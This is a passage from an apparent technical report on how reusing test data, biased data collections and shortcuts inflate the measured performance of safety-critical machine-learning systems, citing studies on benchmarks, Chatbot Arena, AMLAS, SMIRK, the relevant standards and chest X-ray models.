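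Every model was less accurate on the new test sets than on the originals. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equal to about five years of progress. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance could account for only a point or two of the drop.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If adaptive reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them over the most rounds. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, even though they had copied the original procedure closely. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracy returned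 almost exactly to its original ImageNet level.

This is only partly reassuring for a safety claim, because a ranking can hold even when the measured failure rates behind it turn out to be far too low. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, the smallest drop in points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. An older network's error rate roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. A uniformly harder test could produce this pattern, so it is not evidence of adaptive reuse.

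Competitions on Kaggle allow a cleaner measurement, because two random parts of one pool differ in difficulty only by chance. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting, and among the best submissions the effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance and some large gaps.

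Most of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found had an identifiable cause. In some competitions, the organisers had not divided the test data at random. One competition, on decoding brain recordings, had test data from only seven people and put different people in the public and private test sets. Other competitions had tiny test sets, such as one with 209 public and 209 private examples.

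Deliberately tuning a model to the public score can still lower a contestant's final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which the team leading the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results showed a sharp peak that was absent from the private data.

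Mania and colleagues offer one reason why reusing a test set usually does little damage. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. When models make similar errors, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one tends to overstate the accuracy of the others, so luck has less effect on which model scores highest. For models fixed in advance, accounting for this similarity allowed about four times as many evaluations with the same guaranteed margin of error. The standard bound already allowed about 257,000 such models to be tested on 50,000 images with a margin of 1 percentage point.

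Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder algorithm.

### Publishing only the best score

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only one score can mislead readers, even if no version was changed in response to earlier results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The ranking combines these votes, adjusting for the strength of each opponent.

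Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million such comparisons involving 243 models and found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions privately and withhold the scores they did not want published. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with random error of the same size, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the versions' true level. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage would be real, but readers who see only the winning score cannot work out how much.

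The companies also received data to train on. Google's and OpenAI's models took part in an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of comparisons, respectively, which gave their developers many of the visitors' prompts. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering the kinds of requests Arena visitors make, but that skill may not carry over to other uses.

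Several members of the team work at Cohere, which has a stake in the ranking's rules because it enters its own models. The team recommends that the organisers publish every score permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

These findings are consistent with the Kaggle results. Kaggle bases its final ranking on private scores that no contestant has seen, so a lucky public score does not win a prize. On Chatbot Arena, a company published the same score it had selected.

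### Fixing a failure and testing again

Safety engineers have good reason to study failed tests, since the same failure in operation might hurt someone. They naturally respond by adding the failed example to the training data, retraining the model, and running the test again. The model then passes on that example but may still fail on similar ones.

The wheelchair example shows how misleading it can be to reuse a test set. Suppose the detector fails a representative test of 10,000 people, missing 20 of the 50 wheelchair users among them, and the engineers add those 20 to the training data. The retrained detector might then find all 50 wheelchair users in the test set but still miss 30% of those it has never seen.

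| | Wheelchair users missed in test | Others missed in test | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 of 50 | 10 of 9,950 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| After the fix | 0 of 50 | 10 of 9,950 | 0.10% | 0.25% |

The detector now passes comfortably on the test set but still exceeds the limit on the street. On a fresh test set of the same size, it would miss about 25 people, 15 of them wheelchair users.

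Copying test images into training is leakage. A careful team would avoid this and might instead film new scenes that resemble the failures. This is better because the detector has to learn from different images, but the old test set still determined what the team filmed. If all 50 wheelchair users in that test set had manual chairs, the team would probably film manual chairs, and the retest could not show whether the detector recognises powered ones.

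AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning for safety-critical systems, calls for hiding verification data from developers because they can always train on a single failed sample and find a model that avoids that particular failure. That model may not be robust to the general class of failure the sample belongs to. According to AMLAS, developers who know nothing about the verification data can do well on them only by dealing with the whole class.

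Koopman and Wagner are stricter and conclude that any change to the training data calls for fresh test data. Retraining can alter every parameter, so the old results don't show how the retrained model performs. Repeating the old test would catch some new faults, but it cannot give an unbiased failure rate if its earlier results prompted the change. Following this rule is expensive, since ten rounds of fixes, each followed by a test on 10,000 new people, would require labels for 100,000 people.

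### When a claim rests on a handful of failures

The benchmark studies support reusing a large test set to choose between models, but they provide much weaker support for a safety claim. An effect below 1 percentage point is small in a competition where accuracy is around 90%. A limit of 2 misses in 1,000 is 0.2 percentage points, so an error of half a point would hide a detector that misses 7 people in 1,000, more than three times the limit.

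Safety-critical slices also resemble the exceptions in the Kaggle study more than its typical competitions. A test set of 10,000 people may contain only 50 wheelchair users, fewer than the 209 examples that made one competition unreliable. Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that tests with many categories are harder to overfit. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a detector has only two possible outcomes for each person, finding them or missing them.

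Contestants on Kaggle also received much less information than safety engineers do. They saw a score for each submission but not the correct labels. An engineer who opens the 20 failed images learns where the wheelchair users were, how they were lit and what hid them from view. The competition results are therefore weak evidence of how much overfitting occurs when engineers fix failures and retest on the same images.

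Even when a test returns only "pass" or "fail", each additional attempt raises the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 0.3% and passes if it misses at most 20 people out of 10,000 (0.2%). It would pass by luck about 3.5% of the time. If a team submitted 20 equally bad versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passed would be about 51%. The chance would be lower if the versions made similar errors, as Mania and colleagues found for ImageNet models, but the team would need to show how similar they were.

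A strict pass-or-fail gate makes it possible to limit the risk from repeated attempts. If the team learns only whether each model passed and stops at the first pass, it makes another attempt only after an unbroken run of failures. The sequence of models is then as good as fixed in advance, and the chance of releasing a bad one is at most the sum of each bad model's chance of passing. The people holding the verification data can keep that sum low by counting attempts and setting a stricter pass mark at the start. With a limit of 15 misses instead of 20, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.3% would pass about 0.2% of the time, and the chance that any of 20 such versions would pass is at most about 4%. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% would still pass on its first attempt about 95% of the time.

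## A separation procedure for safety claims, and what standards require

Two published schemes describe most of what a strict pass-or-fail gate needs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for building a safety case around a machine-learning component. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes a separately held "certification set" for aircraft. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo flights, and Moss at Stanford University.

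Together the two schemes give a procedure with seven steps, although neither has a rule for the last one:

1. Write data requirements from the safety requirements.
2. Choose the unit by which to split the data.
3. Create training and tuning data, internal test data and verification data.
4. Decide who may see each set.
5. Log every access.
6. Set the pass criteria before testing.
7. Replace the verification data once they have served.

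### From safety requirements to data requirements

Hawkins and colleagues start with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Engineers translate this into measurable properties of the model's output. The model might have to place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and in any lighting the car will encounter.

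The data requirements follow from these, and AMLAS sorts them into four kinds. Relevance means that the data resemble what the system will receive, so images for a car should be taken from the height of the car's camera. Completeness means that the data cover the stated range of conditions, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, for example whether annotators mark a pedestrian's position at the point nearest the road. Balance concerns how much of the data each group supplies. Hawkins and colleagues cite as a warning a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, whose training data came 93.6% from men.

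Complete coverage quickly becomes difficult. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A program can list the combinations with no data, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, but only for conditions that somebody has named. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and they require developers to explain why each gap is tolerable.

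### Dividing the data and controlling access

The unit of the split should match what will be new in operation. For a model that finds runways in camera images during landing, Durand and colleagues kept all images from one landing sequence on the same side of the split. They deliberately trained the model on every runway where they expected the aircraft to fly, including those at 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served, and called this "healthy" overfitting. A certification flight might therefore land on a runway the model had already seen. That is a fair test of a claim about those 65 airports, but a claim about a new airport would need data split by airport.

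AMLAS then calls for three datasets: "development data" (the training and tuning data together), internal test data for checking candidate models, and verification data.

| Data | Purpose | Who sees the examples | What developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning data | Build models and choose settings | Developers | Everything |
| Internal test data | Check candidate models | Developers, but not for training | Scores and failed examples |
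| Verification data | Judge the model proposed for release | Verification team only | Pass or fail |

The internal test data stop being an unbiased measure fairly soon. In one AMLAS example, developers notice in internal testing that the model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, so they collect more of these images. This is sensible engineering, but it is also adaptive reuse of the test data, so the final figure has to come from the verification data.

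Durand and colleagues separate the data as soon as they are collected. A certification team receives the results of every data-collection campaign first, keeps a part and releases the rest to the developers, so developers never see images that later become test data. Engineers whom the US aviation regulator has authorised to review designs may share the team's role. In the runway example, the certification set had 3,488 images, all real, from nine flights. The developers had 27,509 real images from 55 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones.

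A log makes it possible to check that the data were kept separate. AMLAS requires a verification log that records how the team kept the verification data from the developers. Durand and colleagues add version control. For every file, a program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the content, so the team can later show which data it used to test each model. To limit the risk from repeated attempts, the log also needs to include, for every run, including failed ones, the date, the person who ran it, the model version and the result reported to the developers.

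### Pass criteria and used verification data

AMLAS requires at least one test or mathematical proof for every safety requirement. The measures must reflect the possible consequences of an error. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph, yet a plain accuracy score counts both errors the same. For each requirement, the team should record the measure, the limit, the number of examples needed in each important slice of the data and the number of attempts allowed, and date the record before anyone runs the test.

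The procedure also needs a rule for what happens after a failed test. For the runway detector, Durand and colleagues set a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. To illustrate a failed test, they stopped their estimation method early, which gave an estimate of 58 failures in 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well. Narrowing the operational domain this way is legitimate, but if the team used the certification data to choose the boundary, it has fitted its claim to those data and needs fresh data to test the narrower claim.

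Durand and colleagues also forbid developers to retrain on the failed certification examples, but they allow the certification team to describe the failures to developers in general terms. Even this gives developers information about the certification set, so the next model is no longer independent of it.

The safest rule is to retire a verification set as soon as developers learn anything from it beyond the fact that the system failed. A team can prepare by collecting enough data for several sets, sealing each one and opening a new one when needed. Developers may then study every example in the retired set.

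Keeping verification data separate becomes demanding when a company retrains its models continually. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the "data flywheel" that many driving companies use. A company's systems flag probable errors on the road, annotators correct the labels, and the company retrains and redeploys the model, then repeats the cycle. Each new model needs verification data that was not used in that cycle.

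### The SMIRK emergency-braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency-braking system called SMIRK and published the code, the data and the whole safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its operational domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

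SMIRK's radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects detections that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, then split the data so that each figure appeared in only one set. The images otherwise varied so little that putting the same figure in two sets would have made the sets too similar.

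| Set | Human figures | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers from Infotiv, a company in the research consortium, led the verification. They had taken no part in developing the model. With the safety cage switched on, SMIRK met the limits in both tests.

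| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.24% | 2.3% |

The miss rate within 50 metres was ten times higher on the verification data because the safety cage rejected real pedestrians. The pedestrian network on its own missed only 0.18%. The cage added 2,762 misses over all distances, and 2,546 of them (92%) were images of the construction worker. Nobody in the training data was dressed like him, so the cage probably treated him as unfamiliar.

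Nearly all of his misses were within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so we can estimate from the published counts that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of the images at that range. That is above the 7% limit, but the average over all three figures hid it. Borg and colleagues checked one slice separately against the limits. They chose children, whom they considered the most troublesome, and SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres.

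A rejection in a single image can matter, because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once. In the tests of the complete system, however, SMIRK braked in all four scenarios with the construction worker. Withholding a figure from the developers had exposed a weakness that had not shown up in the internal test, but this weakness did not count as a failure because the pass criteria set no separate limit for each figure.

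The pass marks have a weak basis. The 93% comes from AMLAS, which gives it only as an example of what a requirement might look like. Borg and colleagues confirmed that SMIRK could reach this figure, but not that missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable. The limit for sequences also changes within the paper. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% would meet the 3% limit but fail the 1% limit. The discrepancy may be a misprint, but only a dated record of the criteria could settle which limit applied.

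The team tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, out of 2,430 possible combinations of conditions. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost full speed. The 25 scenarios cannot include every pair of conditions, which Borg and colleagues intended them to do, because six pedestrian appearances and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs. Thirteen of the scenarios used pedestrian figures from the training, tuning or internal test data, so this test was less independent than the test of the network.

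The safety case rests on several assumptions that its tests could not check. One is that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. Another is that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will operate. This is easy to accept here because both are the same simulator, but it would be among the hardest claims to support for a real car. Every pedestrian also has the same radar signature, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

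The team also worked out which pedestrians belong to the operational domain from the simulator's catalogue. The catalogue figures they list include no wheelchair users, so wheelchair users fall outside the domain, and nobody checking the data against the requirements would find them missing.

### Representative or deliberately hard test data

The two schemes differ on what the separately held data should contain. Durand and colleagues want the training, tuning and certification sets to represent the operational domain identically. They would include rare cases in the certification set, but weighted to reflect how often they occur. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to test the model "to breaking point" by looking for realistic ways it might fail. Their example is a car with its high beams on, in fog, on a wet and icy road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

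A representative sample will almost never contain such a scene. If the combination occurred once in a million images, a random set of 10,000 would have about a 99% chance of missing it. Representative data are also often too scarce to show that a system meets a very low limit on its failure rate. If a runway detector worked on all nine certification flights, the result would still be compatible with failure on up to 28% of flights. Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate with a statistical method that chooses test cases in simulation.

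Deliberately hard data have the opposite weakness. Suppose a detector fails in 300 of 1,000 scenes that testers picked because they looked difficult. That 30% depends on which scenes the testers thought of, so it is not the failure rate on any road. SMIRK's miss rate of 3.2% has a similar problem, since its verification data give the woman, the child and the construction worker equal weight. If 5% of pedestrians were construction workers and the rest were split equally between women and children, the same results would give a rate of about 1%. Beside a building site, where most pedestrians might be construction workers, the rate could be over 8%.

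Reweighting can partly reconcile the two approaches. A team can collect many examples of a rare condition, then multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share in operation and add the results. For the detector that misses 40% of wheelchair users and 0.1% of everyone else, a test with 1,000 wheelchair users and 9,000 other people would produce about 409 misses, or 4.1%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares, 0.5% and 99.5%, gives the correct overall rate of 0.30%. Testing 1,000 wheelchair users instead of 50 also narrows the margin of error on their miss rate from about 14 percentage points to about 3.

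This weighting works only if the team knows each condition's share and draws examples at random within each condition. A tester looking for failures chooses examples deliberately, perhaps changing the light and the angle until the detector misses someone, so the team cannot know what weight such an example should have.

A safety claim therefore needs both kinds of data, reported separately. The representative set supports an estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error. The hard set supports an account of who searched for failures, for how long and under which conditions, what they found, and what the developers did about it. If teams merged the two sets into one score, they could meet their limit by adding easy examples, and teams that searched harder for failures would score worse.

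The disagreement is smaller in practice than in principle. AMLAS also requires the verification data to cover a sufficient range of inputs representing the operating environment, and Durand and colleagues' simulation method shows the regions where a detector fails. They also note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient for certification.

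### What the standards require

AMLAS and the certification set are proposals that developers may follow or ignore. Standards bodies and regulators have written their own rules about data.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. It adds to two older standards, ISO 26262 on faults in electronic systems and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system performs inadequately. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer.

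The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten principles of good machine-learning practice in January 2025 (N88). In April 2026 it issued a draft on managing AI devices over their lifetime (N93).

In aviation, EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The consultation closed in February 2026. The notice has no legal force, and the specifications would take effect only if EASA adopted them.

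Unlike all of these, Article 10 of the EU AI Act is law. It sets quality requirements for the training, tuning and test data of high-risk AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own sector laws, so Article 10 does not bind their makers directly.

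| Rule | Independence | Representativeness | Bias | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Developers specify how independent the data sets must be | Data must suit the operational domain | Safety analysis looks for hazards from gaps and errors in the data | No, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | The safety case must justify the test data, and an independent assessor reviews the case | Developers argue that the data cover the operational domain | Developers argue that the remaining gaps are acceptable | No, voluntary |
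| IMDRF N88 and draft N93 | N88: "appropriately independent" sets, considering patients, sites and how the data were acquired. N93: model testing on independent data, separate from clinical evaluation | N88: data represent the intended patients in a sample of adequate size | N88: data collection helps to manage unwanted bias | No, principles and a draft |
| EASA concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | Separate training, tuning and test data, with independence among the data requirements | Data are complete and representative for the operational domain | Applicants identify and reduce unwanted bias | No, guidance and a proposal |
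| EU AI Act, Article 10 | The Act defines test data as data for an "independent evaluation" | Data are "sufficiently representative" and suit the place and setting of use | Providers look for biases that could harm health, safety or rights, and act on them | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

All five rows treat independence and representativeness as matters of degree, but none specifies how much is enough. If a developer tests on patients from a second hospital, these texts don't specify whether that hospital must use different scanners, serve a different population or have a different owner. They also don't limit how many times a team may use one test set, or specify how to divide the effort between representative and deliberately hard data. Abbaspour and colleagues (2025) describe the existing standards as high-level guidance and find that researchers have done little to turn the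 desired properties of data into measurable limits.

AMLAS at least recommends more independence for more critical models. A developer might start with test data from other hospitals, then have separate engineers do the verification or, for the most critical models, a separate organisation.

That makes the result depend on who rates the model and how. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a perception model judges suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the feature gets the lowest rating under ISO 26262, which carries no special safety requirements. But an analysis under ISO 21448 found that severe injuries could follow if the model wrongly accepts a road and the driver lets go of the wheel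 when the car still needs steering. A company that used the ISO 26262 rating to decide how independent each test should be would give this model its least independent test.

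## Gaps that training and test data share

A developer can keep all data from any one patient or street on the same side of the split, seal the verification data, count every attempt at the test, and still have a test that cannot find a serious failure. Splitting and sealing control how information moves between the two sets, but they don't supply cases that are missing from both.

Suppose a company films pedestrians in one city between May and September, with one make of camera, and discards any clip too blurred for annotators to label. However the company splits the remaining clips into training and test sets, neither set contains snow, winter coats, severe blur or another camera's colours. These conditions therefore have zero weight in the expected test result. Splitting by street or by week makes the two sets differ from each other, but it doesn't add any of the missing conditions.

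The rule about blurred clips is especially harmful. It removes images because people found them hard to read, but a car on the road has to act on such images too, and its detector is likely to fail on many of them.

### Telling image collections apart

Many compilers of image collections have tried to avoid these gaps by gathering pictures as varied as possible. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, checked how well this had worked for twelve collections then used to train and compare object-recognition systems. They took 1,000 images from each collection and trained a simple classifier to name the collection each image came from. On new images it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

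Subject matter explains some of this, since one collection had more city streets and another more landscapes. But a classifier that saw only cropped pictures of cars still identified which of five collections a picture came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had more side views, and another had a lot of racing cars.

Torralba and Efros then measured how much these differences reduce a classifier's performance. They trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. The scores are average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one.

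| Test images from | Trained on the same collection | Trained on another (mean of five) |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Each row compares classifiers on test images from the same collection, so the difficulty of the images does not explain the gap. The classifiers were weak by today's standards, and each test had only 50 images with a car, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures. Comparing one classifier's scores across collections is less reliable. A person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test images and averaged 33.9 on the other collections, because two of those were very easy.

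Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. The people who compile a collection select certain kinds of picture, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and annotators draw the boundaries of a category differently. The fourth, which they thought researchers neglected most, is that a collection also defines what is *not* a car. When they tested car and person detectors against backgrounds from all six collections, scores fell by about 20% for three of the popular ones. Tests of a braking system have the same problem, because they can count false alarms only for the kinds of roadside clutter that somebody filmed.

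Much larger collections have not removed the gap. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the cross-testing with neural networks that learned from images without labels. On held-out images from each collection, the network trained on that collection did best. On images from a collection named YFCC, the network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76 (lower is better), and one trained on a collection named CC had 1.97. On CC images, the CC network had a loss of 1.76 and the YFCC network had 2.20.

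### How a test rewards a shortcut

A recognisable data source does little harm until it helps a model predict the label. The source then becomes a shortcut, and Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how using it raises scores on an ordinary test. They trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and put each patient's images in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network only for testing.

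Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A network can quickly reduce its training loss by raising its pneumonia estimate for every Mount Sinai image, so it learns to do that without finding any sign of disease in the lungs. Held-out images from the same two hospitals have the same imbalance, so this shortcut also raises the test score.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The next table gives the AUROC for each network and test set.

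| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 when tested on both together, but within either hospital it was about as good as a network trained on that hospital alone. The higher combined score came from comparing patients across hospitals.

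About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia did. A model could therefore score well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without. In 73% of such pairs (0.91 × 0.80), the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the model is right half the time. Adding 0.73 and half of 0.25 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test images.

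To isolate the effect, they built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network did equally well on internal images and on images from Indiana. When they changed the rates to about 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the network's score rose on internal images but not on those from Indiana.

Indiana's figures are uncertain because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Still, 0.815 is higher than either single-hospital network scored there. Pooling data from the two hospitals may well have produced a better model, even though it made the internal test misleading. A company that saw only the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 might wrongly conclude that it should go back to training on one hospital's data.

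### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Their first dataset had 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. In their second, the positive and negative images both came from the region around Valencia in Spain, and they expected this to reduce the opportunity for shortcuts. They kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. Networks trained on either dataset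 scored an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their apparent advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap. It also remained when they counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it probably didn't arise merely because the external test required networks to detect something invisible on an X-ray.

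DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to find out what the networks used. Radiographers put a small letter on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between sources. The researchers swapped the letters between an X-ray of a healthy patient and one of a patient with COVID-19. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the healthy patient. It stayed above 98% for the patient with COVID-19, so the network was also using something else. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect.

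Testing at another hospital exposed these networks' shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests can also miss them. Networks can still recognise a patient's sex, position and the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital. If hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a network that relies on the beam's direction will pass at the second hospital too. It would fail in a clinic that X-rays everyone from the same direction. Passing an external test therefore shows only that a system does not depend on whatever differs between those sites.

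A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. It used networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness, and checked whether that property alone separated positive from negative images. A single property was enough in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the source of the positive Spanish images that DeGrave and colleagues had used. They had paired it with negatives from a different collection, and such pairing can create a shortcut even when each source is sound. This method also finds only the properties that someone built a network to detect.

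According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts are a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models. It adds that collecting more data does not necessarily help. Extra images from the same sources probably would not, because they repeat the same association between source and label.

### Hidden slices under a good average

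An average score can hide failures on one subset of the test data, as it did with the wheelchair users, and developers cannot score that subset separately if nobody has labelled it.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a dangerous failure in a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network detected pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

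About 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, because hospitals X-ray these patients repeatedly during treatment. (With that mix, the overall figure should be about 0.91, so the 0.87 may come from slightly different images or labels.) A drain means that a doctor has already found the problem. A detector would be useful for patients who have not yet been treated, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. For a hospital that wants to catch new cases, the relevant figure is therefore 0.77, but a correct random split of the collection would always have produced the higher overall figure.

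A model can also do badly on a slice simply because its cases are rare or hard to see. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test data, a network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those labelled cervical and 90.0% of those a radiologist rated as subtle. It missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of these were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the 643.

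The radiologist could label drains because they are visible once someone thinks to look, but hospital records rarely list them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures often do not match the information developers have, such as age, sex and hospital. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that checking results by recorded categories misses failures caused by properties of the image signal, because nobody enters those properties in a clinical log. A regulator who receives separate results by sex and age might reasonably feel reassured, even though none of those results would reveal a failure related to drains.

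### Equal scores, different behaviour

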